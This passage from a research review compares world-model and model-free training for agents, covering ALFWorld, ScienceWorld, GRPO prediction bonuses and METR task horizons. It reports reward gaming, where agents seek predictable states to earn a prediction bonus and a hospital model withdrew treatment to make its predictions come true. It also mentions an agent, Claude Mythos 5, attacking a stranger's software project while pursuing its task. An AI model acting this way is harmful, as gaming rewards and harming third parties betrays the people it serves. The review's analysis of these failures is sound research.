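A model-free agent can still outperform one with a world model when data is scarce. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a model-free agent with a median score of 92% on 26 Atari games after two hours of play, compared with 49% for DreamerV3. Even this agent learns partly by predicting its own later internal states.

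All these scores measure reward or progress towards a set goal. They show that a world model can reduce the practice an agent needs, but not whether the model predicts effects that the score leaves out. These are also ordinary world models, so the results provide no evidence for separate causal mechanisms.

### Valuing predicted consequences

For language-model agents, the most informative comparison uses a world model during training and removes it afterwards. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, train agents on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with a reward of 1 for completing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value function $V$ then estimates the chance of success. At each step, the agent proposes four actions, a world model predicts what follows each one, and the value function scores the predicted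 state $\hat s'(a)$:

$$\hat q(a) = V(\hat s'(a)).$$

Suppose the task is to put a clean plate in a cabinet and the agent is holding a dirty one. If washing the plate leads to a predicted state worth 0.8 and storing it leads to one worth 0.3, training makes washing more likely, even if the agent didn't wash the plate this time. To check such comparisons, the method replays some episodes up to a random step, takes a different action there and continues to the end. It gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that recently favored the better action.

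The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. PPO is a standard algorithm for reward training, and SO-PPO is a refined version of it.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar amount of practice | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO, 47% and 22% more practice | 83.1 | 43.8 |
| SO-PPO | 86.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with the replayed episodes | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| The same, plus values learned directly for actions | 84.4 | 46.1 |
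| The same, plus values of predicted states instead | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| Full method, which also trains the value function on predictions | 87.5 | 52.9 |

The full method leads PPO by 24 points on ALFWorld and 14 on ScienceWorld. Replayed episodes alone account for 15 points on ALFWorld. Scoring predicted states adds another 10, while scoring actions directly, without predicting their effects, adds 6. The difference between these two gains is smaller than the variation between training runs with direct scoring, so it doesn't clearly show that predicting the next observation helps. The evidence is stronger on ScienceWorld, where using predictions to train the value function added almost 6 points.

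Gao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which they started from one trained agent and made a single update on the same recorded games with each of two sets of labels. Labels based on predicted consequences raised success from 57.1% to 65.3%, while labels based on the agent's most frequent choice left it at 56.9%, so the content of the predictions mattered. When they used predictions to choose actions directly, success was 66.4%, compared with 56.9% for majority vote and 70.4% with true outcomes. The world model's predictions thus gave 70% of the improvement over majority vote that true outcomes gave.

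The trained agent also prepares better. On tasks that require heating, cooling or cleaning an object, it put the object away too early in 17% of episodes in which it had picked the object up, compared with 41% for PPO. Here the agent is anticipating something that determines its reward. Its world model predicts only one step ahead, and it accounts for later effects through the value function, which can miss harm that nobody penalises.

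The method used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with a similar amount of practice. With more practice, PPO came within five points of the method on ALFWorld, so a developer with a simulator that needs little compute may do about as well by letting the agent practise longer with PPO. The study covers one model with four billion parameters, and SO-PPO's scores come from one training run per environment.

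### Writing down the future

An agent can also learn to describe the future as part of its own reasoning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a two-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast before acting, along with the probability $q$ that its plan would succeed. Later reward training included the term

$$I-(q-I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that states 90% earns 0.99 if it succeeds and loses 0.81 if it fails, so overconfidence is costly.

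The model averaged 50.6% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 46.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and reward training. A version that forecast events without giving probabilities averaged 48.7%. The forecasts helped much less when Zhang and colleagues introduced them only in the last stages of training instead of in the earlier, large-scale training. The model then learned to write plausible forecasts with little predictive content, and scored 47.0%. In mathematics, the gain over ordinary training was only 1.5 points.

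In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with real tools gains little from predicting their output. Their model instead predicts whether a proposed step will advance the task, provide useful information or waste effort, and rewrites wasteful steps before the agent executes them. On six benchmarks for web search, terminal work and programming, agents using the model scored on average 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the strongest alternative. The gain was largest for the smallest agent, perhaps because the editing model was much bigger than the agent. Agents later trained on the edited episodes kept an advantage of 2.2 to 2.6 points without the editor. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also report better results from predicting what the agent needs for its decision than from predicting the whole next observation.

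Such targets focus learning on the task, which weakens foresight. Sun and colleagues label steps by how much they contribute to completing the task, so dropping the shop's column would probably count as progress.

Writing out each change of state makes the largest difference in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, a controlled study by Men, Jin and colleagues (2026). They trained a model from scratch on invented recipes, in which the agent combines materials over up to 20 steps. A version that wrote out what each recipe would produce before acting beat one that acted directly by 9 points on tasks of 1 to 5 steps, 39 points on tasks of 6 to 8 steps and 46 points on longer ones. The direct version learned faster at first but stopped improving at a lower level.

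This growing gap is consistent with prediction helping more at longer horizons, but the written steps also gave the model more computation before each action. Both versions learned by imitating worked examples, so the experiment doesn't compare prediction with reward training. The length of the training tasks also mattered. Models trained only on short tasks failed every long one. When Men and colleagues added 5% of the long examples to a training set of short and medium tasks, the model solved about 11% of the long tasks at least once in eight attempts.

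### Training on wrong or random outcomes

An agent that learns to predict its environment may get better at tasks without using anything it learned about the environment. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by rewarding a seven-billion-parameter model only for predicting the next observation, not for completing tasks. In one version, they replaced the true next observations with real observations from other moments. In another, they ignored the prediction and decided the reward by coin toss. The table shows percentages for ALFWorld.

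| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | One attempt without a list of possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent much worse at predicting but kept 89% of the gain in single-attempt success, and even the coin-toss version kept 73%. When the agent had to write its own commands instead of picking from a list, the version trained on true observations did worst of the three. Results on ScienceWorld were similar, but success rates there were below 2%.

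Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions compared alternative actions more often and spent less time in loops. On ALFWorld, loops took up 25% of steps before training and 2 to 3% afterwards. These findings don't explain why a coin toss would cause the improvement. The agent's weak starting point probably matters. Before training, 63% of its steps failed to produce a valid action even with the list, and 98% failed without it, so almost any training that made its commands more regular could help. A strong agent has less to gain from more regular commands.

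The audit shows that higher success after reward training is weak evidence of better foresight. Accurate prediction may still be useful. True observations did best in single attempts with the list, and Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube experiment in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reward training.

### Why prediction rewards can make training collapse

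Adding a bonus for accurate predictions to the task reward can do active harm. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, traces the problem to a common training method called GRPO. This method runs several attempts at the same task and judges each by its standing in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's average and standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, and their prediction bonuses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the attempt with the best prediction gets $A = 0.015/0.011$, or about 1.3. Making every bonus ten times smaller leaves $A$ the same, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. A bonus meant to have a small influence therefore determines the whole update whenever every attempt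 fails, which is common early in training.

The agent then learns to seek predictable situations, where it fails more often, and this gives the bonus still more influence. All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy reached 100% while success fell to zero. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room. The agent can make its predictions accurate by changing what happens, as the hospital model did when it withdrew treatment.

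Removing the division prevented the collapse, but success was then 51.6%, compared with 52.6% without the bonus, so the predictions had added nothing. Wang also trained the agent to predict the text of the true next observations as an additional exercise. This raised success by about 14 points on average over three runs with a four-billion-parameter model, but training on shuffled observations or random words raised it at least as much. When an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on the true observations, success fell to zero in two of three runs and reached 85% in the third.

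Collapse can have other causes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained only to simulate environments. Its reward training collapsed when many samples began with the same long text, and the developers fixed this by using one step from each episode.

Predicting observations can also interfere with learning to act. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tool output as well as the agent's own actions lowered success by about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The paper suggests that long logs and file listings take up capacity. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) introduced a similar exercise that reuses the agent's practice episodes. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this exercise raised success from 63.5% to 85.4% on ALFWorld but scored 35.6% on ScienceWorld, slightly below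 ordinary PPO.

In most of these failures, one network learns both to act and to predict, but nothing makes it use its predictions to choose between actions. Gao and colleagues trained a separate world model, compared actions by their predicted results and checked the comparisons against real outcomes. Their placebo-like test is the best evidence here that accurate predictions can improve a language-model agent's choices, although it covers only one environment.

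### Agents that complete long tasks

The strongest evidence that agents do not need an explicit causal model is how much they can already do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this time is now up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. This time doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

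An agent must anticipate many effects of its actions to complete such tasks. It has to recognize, for example, that changing one file will break another, or that an experiment needs data the agent hasn't collected yet. The agents have evidently learned enough to do this. The proofs about general agents make this less surprising, though their conditions don't strictly apply. If the trend continues, developers may reasonably prefer more training to building causal models by hand.

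However, the result does not show that reward alone is enough. The leading developers disclose too little about their training to establish how much of it involved predicting tool output or the results of actions. Open models are better documented. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a first stage in which a model learns to predict text, code and scientific literature, then later stages that focus increasingly on long agent tasks and include reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* gives a recipe that omits tool output from one of the middle stages. Neither establishes how the models METR measured were trained, but if those models had a similar first stage, they did not learn from reward alone.

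METR's measure counts the hours of human work in a task, not the delay between an action and its effect, so it also doesn't show how far ahead an agent can foresee consequences. An agent might need only minutes for a task that would take a person a day. Its score depends on the finished work, so the shop's migration would count as a success. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project also shows that a capable agent can pursue its task in ways that could seriously harm others.

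Evaluators could adapt the same tasks to test such foresight. They would keep each environment running after the agent finished, introduce ordinary events such as a repeated request or a change of staff, and compare the damage with what the agent had predicted.

### Which approach suits which situation

The approaches in the table can be combined. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each recommendation, and this evidence can be weaker than the evidence that a problem exists.

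| Situation | Approach the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice is cheap and safe, and the reward captures the outcome | Reward training | Strong in games, moderate for language-model agents |
| Real practice is scarce, but the environment is learnable | Reward training helped by a world model | Moderate: large gains in several games, but some model-free agents match them |
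| The agent has only logs, which record everything that guided past choices | An ordinary predictor, for actions the logs cover | Strong, by proof |
| A hidden cause influenced both the logged actions and the outcome | A randomised trial, or a causal model if someone can record the cause | Strong for prediction, by proof; weak for the success of language-model agents |
| The agent combines familiar actions in a new way | A causal model with separate mechanisms | Moderate, mostly from artificial systems with known variables |
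| The action itself is new | A trial on a copy, or documentation, before relying on a learned model | Moderate for documentation; mostly practical reasoning for trials |
| The effect comes many steps later, but still within the recorded data | Training on long sequences, with fresh observations where possible | Moderate, from simulators and text environments |
| The effect comes months or years later | A long randomised trial, or early indicators if their link to the outcome is well tested | Strong for the trial, moderate for the indicators |
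| Other people or agents respond | A model of the rules plus a range of likely responses | Strong that responses matter, weak that modelling them improves plans |
| The reward omits the harm | A separate prediction of that harm, with a check before the agent acts | Weak: few tests measure delayed side effects |
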